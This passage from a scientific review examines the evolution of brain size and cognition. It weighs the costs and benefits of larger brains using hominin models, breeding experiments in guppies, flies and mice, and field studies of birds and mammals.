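The 2018 model calculated only the evolutionary endpoint. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, applied the same assumptions in a framework that follows change over time. Starting from ancestors with roughly australopithecine-sized brains and bodies, the model again produced a human-sized brain, but without any direct selection for brain size.

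Direct selection is the effect of a trait on fitness when every other trait stays the same. In this model, a female's expected number of offspring depends only on how many mature ovarian follicles (the structures that release eggs) she has at each age. Two females with the same number of follicles at every age have the same expected number of offspring, even if one has a much larger brain.

*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes the larger brain as a by-product of selection for fertility, arising from a genetic correlation. Genes that put more energy into a girl's brain make her more skilled as an adult, so she obtains more energy and can grow more follicles later in life. Selection for those follicles therefore also spreads genes for larger brains.

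The absence of direct selection for brain size follows from the model's assumption that only follicles affect the number of offspring. When González-Forero counted all the effects of brain size, including those that come later through development, selection at first favoured a larger brain at every age. The brain is still useful in this model because it supplies the energy for reproduction. The model adds the possibility that larger brains could evolve because they improve fertility decades later, even if they have no separate effect on survival or mating.

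The result also depends on which ancestor evolution starts from. With some other ancestors, under the same conditions, the model's females evolve to have no brain at all. The model roughly matches the final sizes of six species of *Homo* in the fossil record, but it sometimes reaches them by an odd route. The brain of *Homo habilis*, an early species, swings between about 400 g and nearly 1,000 g before it settles. The brain of *Homo heidelbergensis*, a later species, reaches its final size much earlier than in the fossil record, although the model's timescale is only a rough guess. González-Forero accepts that the work illustrates why the human brain could have evolved but hasn't established why it did.

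### Learning from others

In both versions of the model, a human-sized brain evolves only if extra skill keeps bringing in substantially more energy. If the benefits of learning fall off quickly, brains stay smaller. An animal that has to discover everything for itself may soon run out of useful things it can learn. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have kept learning worthwhile for humans, because young people can keep learning skills that earlier generations worked out.

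McElreath describes the cultural intelligence hypothesis as a combination of the ecological and social explanations. The useful skills are ecological, such as how to find or prepare food, but an animal learns them from others. Suppose a forager can discover five useful techniques in a lifetime on her own, while her group knows fifty. If she had enough memory for twenty, most of it would go unused if she worked alone, but she could fill it by learning from the group.

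Learning from others also makes a flexible brain less risky, because a young animal that copies a competent adult is more likely to acquire the skills it needs. This could help explain why very large brains are rare. An unusually good learner gains little if the animals around it have no skills worth learning, so a species may need some useful traditions before a better brain becomes a net advantage.

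The models don't test this hypothesis, because they contain no teaching, copying or shared knowledge. McElreath therefore considers the connection speculative, and notes that there are few measurements of how quickly people's skills improve with age.

Dunbar and Shultz argue that culture can't easily explain the gradual differences in brain size across primates, because most species show no innovation in how they feed, while a few show a lot. Archaeologists also find long periods in which human ancestors' tools hardly changed, and the changes that did occur don't closely match the growth of the brain. Dunbar and Shultz add that the structure of primate groups can slow the spread of new behaviour, so a larger group isn't necessarily a better place to learn.

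These objections are stronger against culture as a general explanation for primate brains than as an explanation for human brains. The tool record is a problem even for the human case, but stone tools reflect only a small part of what their makers knew. Knowledge of plants, animal tracks or food preparation could have grown for a long time without leaving much evidence.

### A high cost or a missing benefit

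Disagreement about what large brains are for makes it harder to say what limits their size. Isler and van Schaik argue that costs explain most of the variation among primates, which assumes that nearly every species would gain from being cleverer. But if the main benefit of a large brain is in managing complex alliances, finding scarce food or using shared knowledge, many species may have little to gain.

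*Colobus* monkeys, which eat mainly leaves, could fit either explanation. Their diet supplies energy slowly, which makes a large brain hard to fuel. It also takes a long time to digest, and Dunbar and Shultz argue that this leaves too little time for the grooming that holds a large group together. Because a *Colobus* monkey in a small group has fewer relationships to manage and its food is easy to find, it might have no use for a larger brain even if it could fuel one.

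Selection will oppose another gram of brain if growing and maintaining it would reduce an animal's number of offspring by more than the added intelligence would increase it. This is true whether the reduction is 0.02 offspring and the increase 0.01, or the reduction is only 0.01 and the increase 0.005. Two animals could therefore have brains of the same size, one because growing and maintaining more brain tissue would greatly reduce its number of offspring, and the other because more intelligence would hardly help it.

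A species may have a small brain because a larger one would bring little benefit, so small brains are weak evidence for any particular cost, including harm from intelligence itself. Experiments that change brain size can distinguish costs from missing benefits by measuring both.

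## Breeding experiments on brain size and learning

Artificial selection, in which people choose which animals breed in each generation, can show what a larger brain causes, which comparisons between species can't. Researchers can breed one population from its largest-brained members and another from its smallest-brained members, and give both the same food, company and living space. If the large-brained population ends up with smaller guts, differences in diet or group life can't be the reason.

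The difference could still be due to chance. In a small population, some families happen to leave more young than others, so traits drift up or down over the generations. Researchers therefore start several separate pairs of lines. If breeding for brain size had no effect on the gut, the large-brained line would have the smaller gut in about half of the pairs. The chance of this happening in all three of three pairs is:

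1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

A result that would occur by chance one time in eight is not very convincing on its own, so the size of the differences matters too. Drift is unlikely to explain a gap much wider than the usual spread among lines bred in the same way.

Replicated lines still don't show exactly how a cost arises. A gene that enlarges the brain may also shrink the gut directly, which would make the smaller gut a side effect of the gene and not a way of saving energy for the brain. Either way, selection for larger brains would also produce smaller guts.

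### Breeding guppies for brain size

The best-known experiment of this kind uses guppies, small tropical fish that give birth to live young. Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their colleagues began breeding them for brain size in 2011, using descendants of more than 500 wild fish from a river in Trinidad. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, describe the procedure:

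1. Set up three separate populations of 75 breeding pairs.
2. Let each pair produce at least two broods, then kill the parents and weigh their brains, which is impossible in a living fish.
3. Work out how far each parent's brain is above or below the size expected for its body length, and add the two parents' values together.
4. In each population, use the offspring of the 15 highest-scoring pairs to start a large-brained line and the offspring of the 15 lowest-scoring pairs to start a small-brained line.
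5. Repeat the selection within each of the six lines, never mating full siblings.

Genes account for about 63 percent of the variation in guppy brain size, so the lines separated quickly. After two generations, the large-brained fish had brains 9 percent larger than those of the small-brained fish, with no difference in adult body size. By the fifth generation the gap was 15.4 percent, and the large-brained fish had 11.9 percent more neurons (Boussard, Buechel and colleagues, 2020, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*).

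All of these figures compare large-brained lines of fish with small-brained ones. There were no unselected lines, so a difference could come from enlarging the brain in one set or from shrinking it in the other.

### Do guppies with larger brains learn better?

The first learning test used cards with either two or four symbols. During training, each female found food only on the side of the tank that showed her number. The researchers then put up the cards without food and noted which side she swam to first. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones.

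In *Costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain*, Healy and Rowe (2013) doubted that this showed better cognition. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied to their objections in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*.

Several of the doubts were about appetite. If small-brained fish ate less during training, they had fewer chances to connect the symbols with food. Large-brained fish might also have been hungrier because their brains needed more energy. Kotrschal and colleagues answered that the fish had no other food during the experiment. In a separate test of 24 females, the small-brained fish accepted an unfamiliar pellet slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

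In *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015) later measured food intake and found no significant difference between the lines. Large-brained females ate an average of 46.7 pellets per meal and small-brained females 37.4, each with a standard error of 7.3. The test used only 12 tanks of fish, so it could easily have missed a real 25 percent difference in appetite.

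Healy and Rowe also suggested that the large-brained females might have preferred four symbols before training. Kotrschal and colleagues had tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no significant preference linked to brain size. Healy and Rowe objected that these were different fish from the trained ones, but both samples were drawn at random from all three pairs of lines, so a bias would be unlikely to appear only in the trained fish.

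Another objection was that the fish trained with four small symbols or two large ones but were tested with symbols that were all the same size. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that changing the sizes is a standard way to stop fish from using size as a clue, and that it might hide a difference in learning but couldn't explain the one they found.

Healy and Rowe proposed that large-brained fish might pay more attention to what they see, while small-brained fish rely more on smell. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that each region takes up the same share of the brain in both sets of lines. This reply is less convincing, because the visual region of a larger brain is still larger in absolute terms, and a fish might come to rely more on vision without any change in the proportions of its brain.

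Tests with other rewards and tasks make the original conclusion more plausible. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found that large-brained males learned the route through a maze to a female faster than small-brained males did. Hunger can't explain that result, although large-brained males might have been keener to reach the females.

Boussard and colleagues gave 96 female fish a harder problem. Each fish learned that food lay under a red disc but not a yellow one, or the reverse. After 30 trials the researchers swapped the colours, and they made ten swaps in all. An animal that works out the general rule ("if the usual colour fails, switch") should make fewer mistakes with each swap.

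Brain size did not affect how well the fish learned the first colour. After the swaps, large-brained females learned the new colour faster on average. They also made more mistakes on the first trial after a swap, which Boussard and colleagues interpret as better memory, since a fish that remembers last week's colour will try it first. But neither group worked out the general rule. Both made more errors as the swaps went on, and by the end of the trials after the last swap they were only slightly better than chance. A brain about 15 percent larger seems to have helped guppies learn and remember particular facts, without giving them the more flexible strategy that some other species develop on such tests.

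Which part of the brain grows may matter as well. Researchers have since bred guppies for the size of the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, producing a difference of about 10 percent in five generations. Fish with larger telencephalons did better on tests of flexibility, self-control and working memory, but not on simple conditioning. Their shoals also make decisions faster when a predator threatens, according to *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals*.

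### What the larger brain cost the guppies

The table compares large-brained guppies with small-brained ones.

| Trait | Result in large-brained fish |
|---|---|
| Gut size | 8% smaller in females, 20% smaller in males |
| Number of offspring | Lower |
| Early growth | Slower in females, no difference in males |
| Efficiency of digestion | No significant difference |
| Innate immune response | Weaker |
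| Adaptive immune response | No significant difference |
| Females alive after 13 weeks with a predator | 50.2%, against 43.6% |
| Males alive after 13 weeks with a predator | 38.3%, against 40.0% (not significant) |
| Lifespan without predators | 1,044 days, against 1,274 |

The smaller guts of large-brained guppies fit the expensive tissue hypothesis, at least in this species. Large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks but caught up by adulthood. Slow early growth could still reduce fitness in the wild, because a guppy's survival and age at first breeding depend heavily on its size.

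Kotrschal, Kolm and Penn (2016), in *Selection for brain size impairs innate, but not adaptive immune responses*, tested immunity by swapping single scales between large- and small-brained fish. Small-brained fish rejected the foreign scale more strongly in the first eight days, when the response depends mostly on the fast, general (innate) part of the immune system. The two groups responded about equally to a second scale from the same partner three weeks later, after there had been time for a specific (adaptive) response to develop. The experiment didn't expose the fish to any infection, so it doesn't show whether the weaker early response of large-brained fish leads to more disease.

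For the predator experiment, Kotrschal and colleagues built six artificial streams and put 800 guppies in each, half of them large-brained. Large- and small-brained females survived equally well until the researchers added a pike cichlid, a fish that hunts guppies in the wild. After that, large-brained females survived better. One reason may be that they were more cautious. Inspecting predators is risky, and *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* (van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues, 2015) found that large-brained females spent less time approaching a model predator to inspect it. Large-brained males are more colourful, which may have made them easier to see and cancelled out any advantage.

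The result reversed without predators. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, kept 60 fish in separate tanks with plenty of food, and the small-brained fish lived 22 percent longer than the large-brained ones. All three pairs of lines showed the same trend. The shorter lifespan of large-brained fish may rarely matter in rivers with many predators, where few guppies would live for three years. In the artificial streams, a single predator killed about half of the fish in three months.

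These experiments measured survival and reproduction separately, so they don't show whether the larger brain was a net benefit. For example, if a female were 15 percent more likely to survive but had 10 percent fewer young in each brood, her expected number of offspring would rise by about 3.5 percent (1.15 × 0.90 = 1.035). If her broods were 20 percent smaller, it would fall by 8 percent (1.15 × 0.80 = 0.92). The stream experiment may also have overstated the larger brain's advantage in the wild, because the researchers fed the fish nearly as much as they would eat.

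### Breeding fruit flies for learning

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for learning ability rather than brain size. They offered the flies two flavours of food on which to lay eggs and made one bitter. Later they offered both flavours without the bitterness, and bred from the eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Later generations were much better at this task. In at least one set of populations, the improvement carried over to a test with a different behaviour and different stimuli, so selection had not simply produced a fixed dislike of one flavour.

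Flies bred for better learning were less able, as larvae, to compete for scarce food. Kolß and Kawecki (2008), in *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress*, tested whether the trade-off also works in reverse, and found that flies whose ancestors had adapted to poor food were worse at learning. In *Adaptation to Abundant Low Quality Food Improves the Ability to Compete*, flies whose ancestors had lived on poor food for 84 generations were better at competing for small amounts of rich food. Poor food therefore seems to favour strong competitors that learn badly.

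Learning also trades off against lifespan. Flies bred for learning died younger. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) found that flies bred for long life were almost 40 percent worse at learning when young, although the difference disappeared with age. Because the trade-off appears whichever trait researchers select for, it is much less likely to be a chance feature of one set of fly lines.

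Competition for mates may be one reason flies keep the ability to learn despite these drawbacks. Males normally fight off rivals and court several females. Brian Hollis and Kawecki forced male flies into monogamy, and after a few dozen generations without this competition, the males had become worse at learning (New York Times, 2014).

Flies don't always respond to selection for learning. *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* reports that selection changed how flies climbed but not how well they learned. An animal's maze score depends on how it moves as well as what it remembers, and selection can act on either, which is a reason to test any line of "better learners" on several tasks, as the researchers did with the guppies.

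### The cost of having an ability and the cost of using it

The ability to learn takes resources even if an animal never learns anything, because the animal has to grow and maintain the necessary tissue. It also uses additional energy, nutrients or time each time it learns.

Researchers measure a standing cost by comparing good learners with ordinary ones when neither has anything to learn. The fruit flies' shorter lives and their larvae's weaker ability to compete are standing costs. To measure a usage cost, researchers compare animals that have to learn with animals that have the same genes but don't have to learn. Mery and Kawecki (2004) made this comparison in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster* and found that flies on limited food laid fewer eggs if they had to keep learning.

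The two costs affect evolution differently. If an animal uses an ability n times in its life, gains b offspring from each use, and loses u offspring per use and s offspring in standing costs, the ability is worth having when:

n × (b − u) > s

If having the ability to learn reduces an animal's offspring by 0.3, and each use adds 0.05 but takes away 0.02, the animal has to use the ability more than ten times to benefit. An animal whose surroundings hardly change may never use it that often and would do better with fixed habits. If the ability reduced offspring only when used, an animal that had no need to learn would lose nothing by having it.

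The ability to learn fast does not always put an animal at a large disadvantage. *What are the costs of learning?* reports that parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in or on other insects, lived as long, had as much fat and laid as many eggs when bred for fast learning as ordinary wasps did. The only sign of a disadvantage was that learning gradually declined once the researchers stopped selecting for it, which suggests that faster learners were leaving slightly fewer young. However, the wasps lived in comfortable conditions, whereas the harm to the flies' larvae appeared when food was short.

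Breeding animals for better learning can reduce their survival but increase their reproduction. *The quick are the dead* summarizes earlier selection experiments in which male worms (*Caenorhabditis remanei*) bred to learn smells better were less active and more likely to die, but fathered more offspring. Measuring only survival would have made better learning look harmful.

### Mice that learned faster without larger brains

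When the first guppy results appeared, Leslie Aiello said in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies" and wanted similar work on mammals such as mice. In *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues (2022) studied mice from lines bred for high or low energy use at rest instead of brain size, so the experiment shows how changes in metabolism affect the brain and learning. They compared these mice with four lines bred for high oxygen use while swimming and four unselected lines.

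Mice with high resting energy use had larger guts, livers, hearts and kidneys, but not significantly larger brains. This is evidence against a trade-off between brain and gut in these mice, although it doesn't show how breeding mice for larger brains would affect the gut.

The high-energy mice were nevertheless the best learners. Each mouse carried a microchip and lived in a group cage that recorded which drinking bottles it chose. The high-energy mice learned faster than the others to choose a bottle of sugar water and to avoid a bitter one. They were no more active and drank no more of the sugar water, so restlessness or a stronger taste for sugar probably doesn't explain the difference.

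A third test is harder to interpret. The mice received mild shocks in an unfamiliar cage and returned to it the next day without shocks. Low-energy mice stopped freezing in fear sooner. Goncerzewicz and colleagues count this as worse performance, but these mice may have either forgotten the shocks or learned faster that the cage was now safe.

The high-energy mice may have learned faster because their synapses, the connections between neurons, changed more easily. In slices of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, repeated stimulation strengthened synapses most in high-energy mice and least in low-energy mice. Better learning may therefore need more energy but not more brain tissue. If so, estimates based on brain size alone would leave out some of that energy.

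Drift is a greater concern here than in the guppies, because there was only one high-energy line and one low-energy line. Goncerzewicz and colleagues calculated how far apart two lines should drift by chance, and the difference in how much the synapses strengthened was much larger. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a second pair of lines would be better evidence.

With unlimited food in the laboratory, the high-energy mice ate more, learned faster and put more energy into reproduction. Eating more would be a disadvantage only when food ran short, and the experiment didn't test this.

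### Did better learners pursue other goals?

Under the control hypothesis, greater intelligence should at some point reduce fitness by leading animals to pursue things that don't help them reproduce. None of these experiments showed this. Large-brained guppies had fewer young, as the hypothesis might predict, but they also had smaller guts, weaker innate immunity and shorter lives, which a change in goals wouldn't easily explain. A shortage of energy or side effects of the same genes could account for all four.

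When researchers observed how the better learners behaved, the animals mostly seemed to use their intelligence to survive and reproduce. Large-brained male guppies used it to reach females, and large-brained females took fewer risks with predators. The flies that laid fewer eggs while learning were short of food, so they may have lacked the nutrients to make more.

This is only weak evidence against the control hypothesis, because the experiments weren't designed to test it and involved small differences in ability among animals whose feeding and mating depend heavily on inherited responses. A direct test would give better and worse learners equal amounts of food, offer them a reward that competes with mating or caring for young, and count each group's offspring. If the better learners chose the reward more often and left fewer young as a result, the loss would come from pursuing the reward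 rather than from the energy their brains used.

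## Natural selection against larger brains and better cognition

The breeding experiments show that larger brains and faster learning can reduce an animal's number of offspring or shorten its life. In the wild, these harms could be great enough for natural selection to favour smaller brains or worse learners, but a lineage can also lose brain tissue or cognitive ability for other reasons. Suppose some birds that hide seeds for the winter settle on an island, and a thousand generations later their descendants have smaller brains and worse memories. The table gives four possible explanations.

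| Explanation | What happened to the birds |
|---|---|
| Selection against brain tissue | Food was scarce, so birds with less brain tissue to feed survived better, although a good memory was still useful |
| Selection against an ability | Birds with good memories kept returning to the same hiding places, where hawks caught them |
| Relaxed selection | Food was plentiful all winter, so forgetful birds left as many young as the others and harmful mutations built up |
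| By-product | Selection favoured smaller bodies, and the genes that shrank the body also shrank the brain |

These explanations can overlap. Once the birds stop needing to remember where their seeds are, the energy used for memory no longer benefits them, so selection may start to shrink the brain tissue involved.

Of the four, only selection against an ability would support the control hypothesis. Detecting it requires records of how the animals behaved and how many offspring they had.

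### Slow learners that survived longer

The best candidate for selection against a cognitive ability comes from pheasants. For *The quick are the dead*, Joah Madden and colleagues raised chicks from hatching, tested them at four to five weeks old and released them on an English farm at ten weeks. Each chick first learned which wells held mealworms. These were the wells furthest from the door in 2014, and the wells with blue rather than green borders in 2015. The researchers then moved the worms to the other wells. Biologists often use this test, called reversal learning, to measure flexibility.

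Sixty days after release, 76 of the 154 birds were alive. On average, the survivors had been about 30 percent slower in the reversal test than the birds that died. The effect was similar in both years, but when the researchers analysed the years separately it was statistically significant only in 2014.

The scoring method makes this harder to interpret. The researchers subtracted the share of correct choices in a bird's first 15 attempts from the share in its last 15. A bird that switches almost at once and gets 12 of the first 15 and 14 of the last 15 right scores 2/15, or 0.13. A bird that gets 3 of the first 15 and 12 of the last 15 right scores 9/15, or 0.60. The first bird learned faster but has the lower score, so some of the "slow" birds may have learned very quickly.

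If the survivors really were less flexible, a shortage of energy doesn't seem to be the reason. Fast reversers were no lighter at release, and the researchers found no birds that had clearly starved, although the cause of death was hard to establish because animals had partly eaten the carcasses. The result might instead be a by-product of selection against boldness, because fast reversers had also explored more as chicks. But that correlation was weak (0.21), and exploration didn't predict survival.

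Madden and colleagues suggest that inflexibility may have been useful on this farm. The feeders always had grain, so a bird could safely keep to one place, while a bird that kept trying alternatives would meet more predators. This would be selection against an ability because the ability itself leads the animal into harm, as in the control hypothesis. However, among birds still alive the following March, fast reversers had not visited significantly more feeders than slow ones. The advantage of inflexibility may also disappear where food is less predictable. The study didn't measure how many young the birds had.

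Even a real difference in survival changes later generations only if the ability is heritable, as Vámos, McCallum and Shaw (2025), in *The heritability of spatial memory and caching behaviour in a food-storing bird*, point out. Geneticists predict the change with the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is the difference in average trait value between the animals that breed and the whole population, h² is the share of variation that comes from inherited genetic differences, and R is the expected change in the next generation. *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* reports that consistent differences between pheasants account for 4 to 26 percent of the variation in their scores on related tasks. Heritability is usually no higher than this share. If the breeding birds scored 0.2 standard deviations below average and heritability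 was 0.1, the next generation would score only 0.02 standard deviations lower.

### Better memory and longer life

Selection favours better memory in mountain chickadees, small North American birds that hide tens of thousands of food items each autumn and rely on them through the winter. *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees* (Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of 227 wild birds with a set of eight feeders. Each bird wore an electronic tag that opened only one feeder, and the researchers counted how many wrong feeders the bird tried before the right one. A bird choosing at random without repeating a feeder would average 3.5 errors per visit.

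Birds with better spatial memory lived longer. The statistical model predicts an average lifespan of 3.1 years for the best performers and 1.2 years for the worst. The relationship held among the 178 birds that survived their first winter, so deaths among inexperienced birds can't fully explain it. The test is unlikely to have caused the difference in lifespan, because every bird eventually got a seed on each visit and poor performers visited as often as good ones.

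Welklin and colleagues also changed each bird's feeder to test reversal learning. Among 207 birds, performance on this test was not significantly linked to lifespan. Selection therefore seems to favour the kind of memory the birds need to find food, while this measure of flexibility makes little difference. That doesn't fit the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which predicts that flexible animals survive better in harsh places.

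Two studies of small mammals also found that animals that did better on cognitive tests lived longer, though the studies differ on which abilities matter. Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, tested 143 mice in a dry region. Mice that were better at solving problems and at holding back an unhelpful response lived longer, but a combined score for general intelligence didn't predict survival. Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*, tested 198 grey mouse lemurs and found that good performers lived longer, as did heavier and more exploratory animals. Good performers tended to explore less, so lemurs may have two ways to do well, one careful and accurate and the other fast and bold.

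### Clever parents and number of young

The results for breeding are more mixed. In *Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness*, Ashton, Ridley and colleagues (2018) gave four tests to 56 wild Australian magpies. A general factor explained 64.6 percent of the variation in their scores. Females that scored higher on this factor hatched more clutches and raised more young to independence each year.

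Only 22 females contributed to the magpie breeding results, so a few exceptional mothers could have a large effect on them. Magpies in larger groups also scored higher on the cognitive tests, but group size didn't explain why high-scoring females had more young. These females weren't better at finding food either, and Ashton and colleagues don't know how cognitive ability helped them breed.

Southern pied babblers, another group-living bird, show the opposite pattern. Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, tested 38 birds and found that those with lower general scores produced more fledglings per year. This could be selection against general ability, but there are other explanations. Older females scored worse and tended to have more fledglings, so age could account for part of the link. The breeding records also covered more than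 ten years, while the tests ran from 2018 to 2021, so some of the breeding came before the tests. Raising many young may have worn the parents down and made them worse at learning.

A cognitive ability can also help one part of reproduction and harm another. Cole, Morand-Ferron and colleagues (2012) briefly took 468 wild great tits into captivity, gave them an unfamiliar problem and followed their breeding after release (*Cognitive ability influences reproductive life history variation in the wild*). Females that solved the problem laid larger clutches, apparently because they used their surroundings more efficiently. But solvers abandoned their nests more often, which roughly cancelled out the benefit of larger clutches.

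For example, suppose solvers lay 9 eggs and abandon 20 percent of their nests, while other females lay 8 eggs and abandon 10 percent:

9 × 0.8 = 7.2

8 × 0.9 = 7.2

Neither problem-solvers nor non-solvers have an advantage, although solvers would appear to have one if researchers counted only eggs. Abandoning a nest isn't necessarily a mistake, since a bird that gives up on a failing brood may live to breed again. Researchers would need to count offspring over the birds' lifetimes to tell whether solvers were at a disadvantage.

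### The pattern across 45 studies

These studies are well known partly because they found an effect. *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of 26 species that tested animals' cognition and then recorded their survival, breeding or a substitute measure such as foraging success. Of the 211 relationships reported between test performance and these outcomes, 149 were not statistically significant. Animals that performed better on the tests fared better in 48 cases and worse in 14.

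If cognition had no effect on fitness and researchers had published every result, about 11 of 211 tests would be significant at the usual 5 percent level, roughly five in each direction. The 48 positive results far exceed that number. The 14 negative results also exceed it, but selective publication could more easily explain their excess. Larger studies were less likely to report a significant effect, a common sign of selective publication. More than two-thirds of the significant results were restricted in some way, such as applying to only one sex. None of the studies had registered its analysis in advance.

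Researchers were more likely to find a relationship when they measured survival than when they measured reproduction. In the review's model, the chance of a significant result was 43 percent for survival and 9 percent for reproduction. One reason may be that the measures of reproduction were poor. None covered an animal's whole contribution to later generations, and the best counted only the young from a single year that survived to independence.

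We would also expect weak results if selection had already brought an ability close to the best level for the species. Animals above or below that level would do only slightly worse, so a straight line fitted to the data would be nearly flat, even though selection was working against both lower and higher ability. The field studies therefore give little evidence that better cognition generally harms wild animals, but they also don't show that more of it would generally help.

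### Smaller brains where energy is scarce

The evidence for selection against brain tissue is stronger, because brains have become smaller in places where energy is hard to get. At high elevation, a small mammal burns more energy to stay warm in the cold air but has less oxygen to burn it with. Nengovhela, Ivy and colleagues (2023) scanned 113 rodent skulls from high and low elevations to measure the space inside the braincase (*Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions*). For a given skull length, this space was smaller at high elevation in North American deer mice and African laminate-toothed rats. A third group showed no significant difference, but it included only 11 skulls.

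The deer mice give the best evidence that genes are responsible. Some were wild mice from 4,350 or 430 metres above sea level, and others grew up in a laboratory at sea level with parents from one of those elevations. The difference in braincase size between mountain and lowland mice was larger in the laboratory, where it should have disappeared if thin air or poor food had simply stunted the mountain mice. Laboratory mice with mountain parents had the smallest braincases of all.

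Nengovhela and colleagues suggest that low oxygen makes the brain swell, which partly hides the inherited reduction in brain size in wild mountain mice. Such swelling would also make braincase volume a less reliable guide to the amount of brain tissue. The study didn't measure energy use or test how well the mice learned, so the link to energy is inferred from where they live. Still, rodents on two continents changed in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

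Islands also often have limited food, and some island mammals evolved very small brains. The standard example is the extinct Balearic mouse goat, *Myotragus balearicus*. *Virtual endocast of the Late Miocene Hoplitomeryx matthei* (Orgebin, van der Geer and colleagues, 2025) gives its encephalization quotient as 0.44 on a scale made for hoofed mammals. But its brain was only about 17 percent smaller than those of mainland relatives from the Late Miocene, and it may have inherited much of its small brain size from a mainland ancestor.

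Orgebin and colleagues scanned two skulls of *Hoplitomeryx*, a five-horned ruminant that lived on an ancient island in what is now Italy. They estimated its brain at 73 g and its body at about 29 kg, which gives an encephalization quotient of 0.68. This is lower than the quotients of most of its mainland relatives but slightly higher than the 0.63 of a living wild sheep, so island life seems to have had little effect on its brain size.

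By contrast, most foxes on California's Channel Islands appear to have evolved relatively larger brains. Schoenberger, Wang and Edmands (2025), in *Increased brain size of the dwarf Channel Island fox*, compared 287 skulls of island foxes and mainland grey foxes. Island foxes are only about two-thirds the size of mainland ones, but on five of the six islands they have larger brains for their body size. On San Nicolas, the most isolated island, they have smaller ones. Schoenberger and colleagues suggest that food there may be too scarce to support a larger brain. However, foxes on San Miguel, a smaller island than San Nicolas, have relatively large brains.

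Much of the apparent increase in the other foxes' quotient may come from their smaller bodies, since shrinking to two-thirds of the weight would by itself raise it by about 31 percent. When Schoenberger and colleagues compared brain volume with skull length instead, the lines for island and mainland foxes didn't differ significantly. So the foxes' brains may have changed less than their bodies without any selection for greater intelligence.

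Body size is a less likely explanation for the larger brains of island birds. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* compared 110 pairs of closely related island and mainland birds. The island species had relatively larger brains, and the difference was largely independent of changes in body size.

Living on an island therefore doesn't reliably shrink the brain. Many islands also have fewer predators, so relaxed selection, as well as scarce food, could explain a smaller brain. Brains have also shrunk elsewhere. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* lists decreases in birds, bats, cattle and their relatives, elephants and hippopotamuses, and island life can account for only some of them.

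### Did human brains stop growing?

Human ancestors' brains grew for most of the past two million years, but the growth seems to have slowed. In Kara-Yakoubian's *Evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs* (2025), the researcher Jeffrey Stibel argues that energy needs and climate were responsible. Stibel analysed about 800 skull measurements from the genus *Homo*, grouped into periods of 100,000 years. Brain size rose strongly until about 300,000 years ago, then more slowly until it peaked about 100,000 years ago.

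Brains give off heat, which is harder to lose in a warm climate. Stibel found that brains were larger in glacial periods than in the warmer periods between them. He proposes that the costs of a larger brain eventually outweighed its benefits, partly because people could use tools, language and shared knowledge to do some of the brain's work. In his account, selection against additional brain tissue acted together with weaker selection for greater individual ability.

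The fossil evidence fits this proposal but doesn't test it well. The sample has 690 skulls from modern humans and only 99 from all other kinds of *Homo*, so the early record is much thinner. The difference between glacial and warmer periods was significant only in the last 100,000 years, so it is weak evidence about why growth slowed 200,000 years earlier. People in cold climates also tend to have larger bodies, which usually have larger brains, and skulls alone can't separate that effect from selection on the brain itself.

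In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) found that human brains became smaller within the last 3,000 years. They used 985 fossil and modern skulls to look for dates at which the trend in brain size changed, and also found that the increase in size sped up about 2.1 million and 1.5 million years ago. They suggest that people could manage with smaller brains because they increasingly stored knowledge outside their heads and made decisions in groups, and they compare this with the division of labour in ant colonies.

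In *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?* (2022), Villmoare and Grabowski reanalysed the data and found no reduction. More than half of the skulls came from the last 100 years, and only 23 came from the period most important to the claim. Those 23 came from places as far apart as England, China and Mali, where complex societies arose at different times. They argue that human brain size has been stable for at least 30,000 years and probably since our species began.

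In a reply, *Human brains have shrunk* (2023), DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues maintain that the reduction is real. They point out that long before their own study, anthropologists had reported, from several independent lines of evidence, that brains had shrunk since the last Ice Age. They also call for more research on when and why this happened.

The criticism mainly weakens the date. Twenty-three skulls from scattered populations are too few to place a worldwide change within the last 3,000 years, although brains could still have shrunk earlier, since the Ice Age. DeSilva and colleagues used the date to reject other explanations, including smaller bodies, the change to a farming diet and a human version of the process that gave domestic animals smaller brains. If the reduction began earlier, those explanations become possible again, and some of them would make the smaller brain a by-product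 of other changes, without selection against intelligence.

### Genetic variants associated with schooling

Geneticists can look for more recent selection without measuring brains. They have found thousands of genetic variants that are slightly more common in people who spent longer in education. A polygenic score adds up a person's variants, each multiplied by the strength of its association with schooling:

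score = (effect₁ × copies₁) + (effect₂ × copies₂) + …

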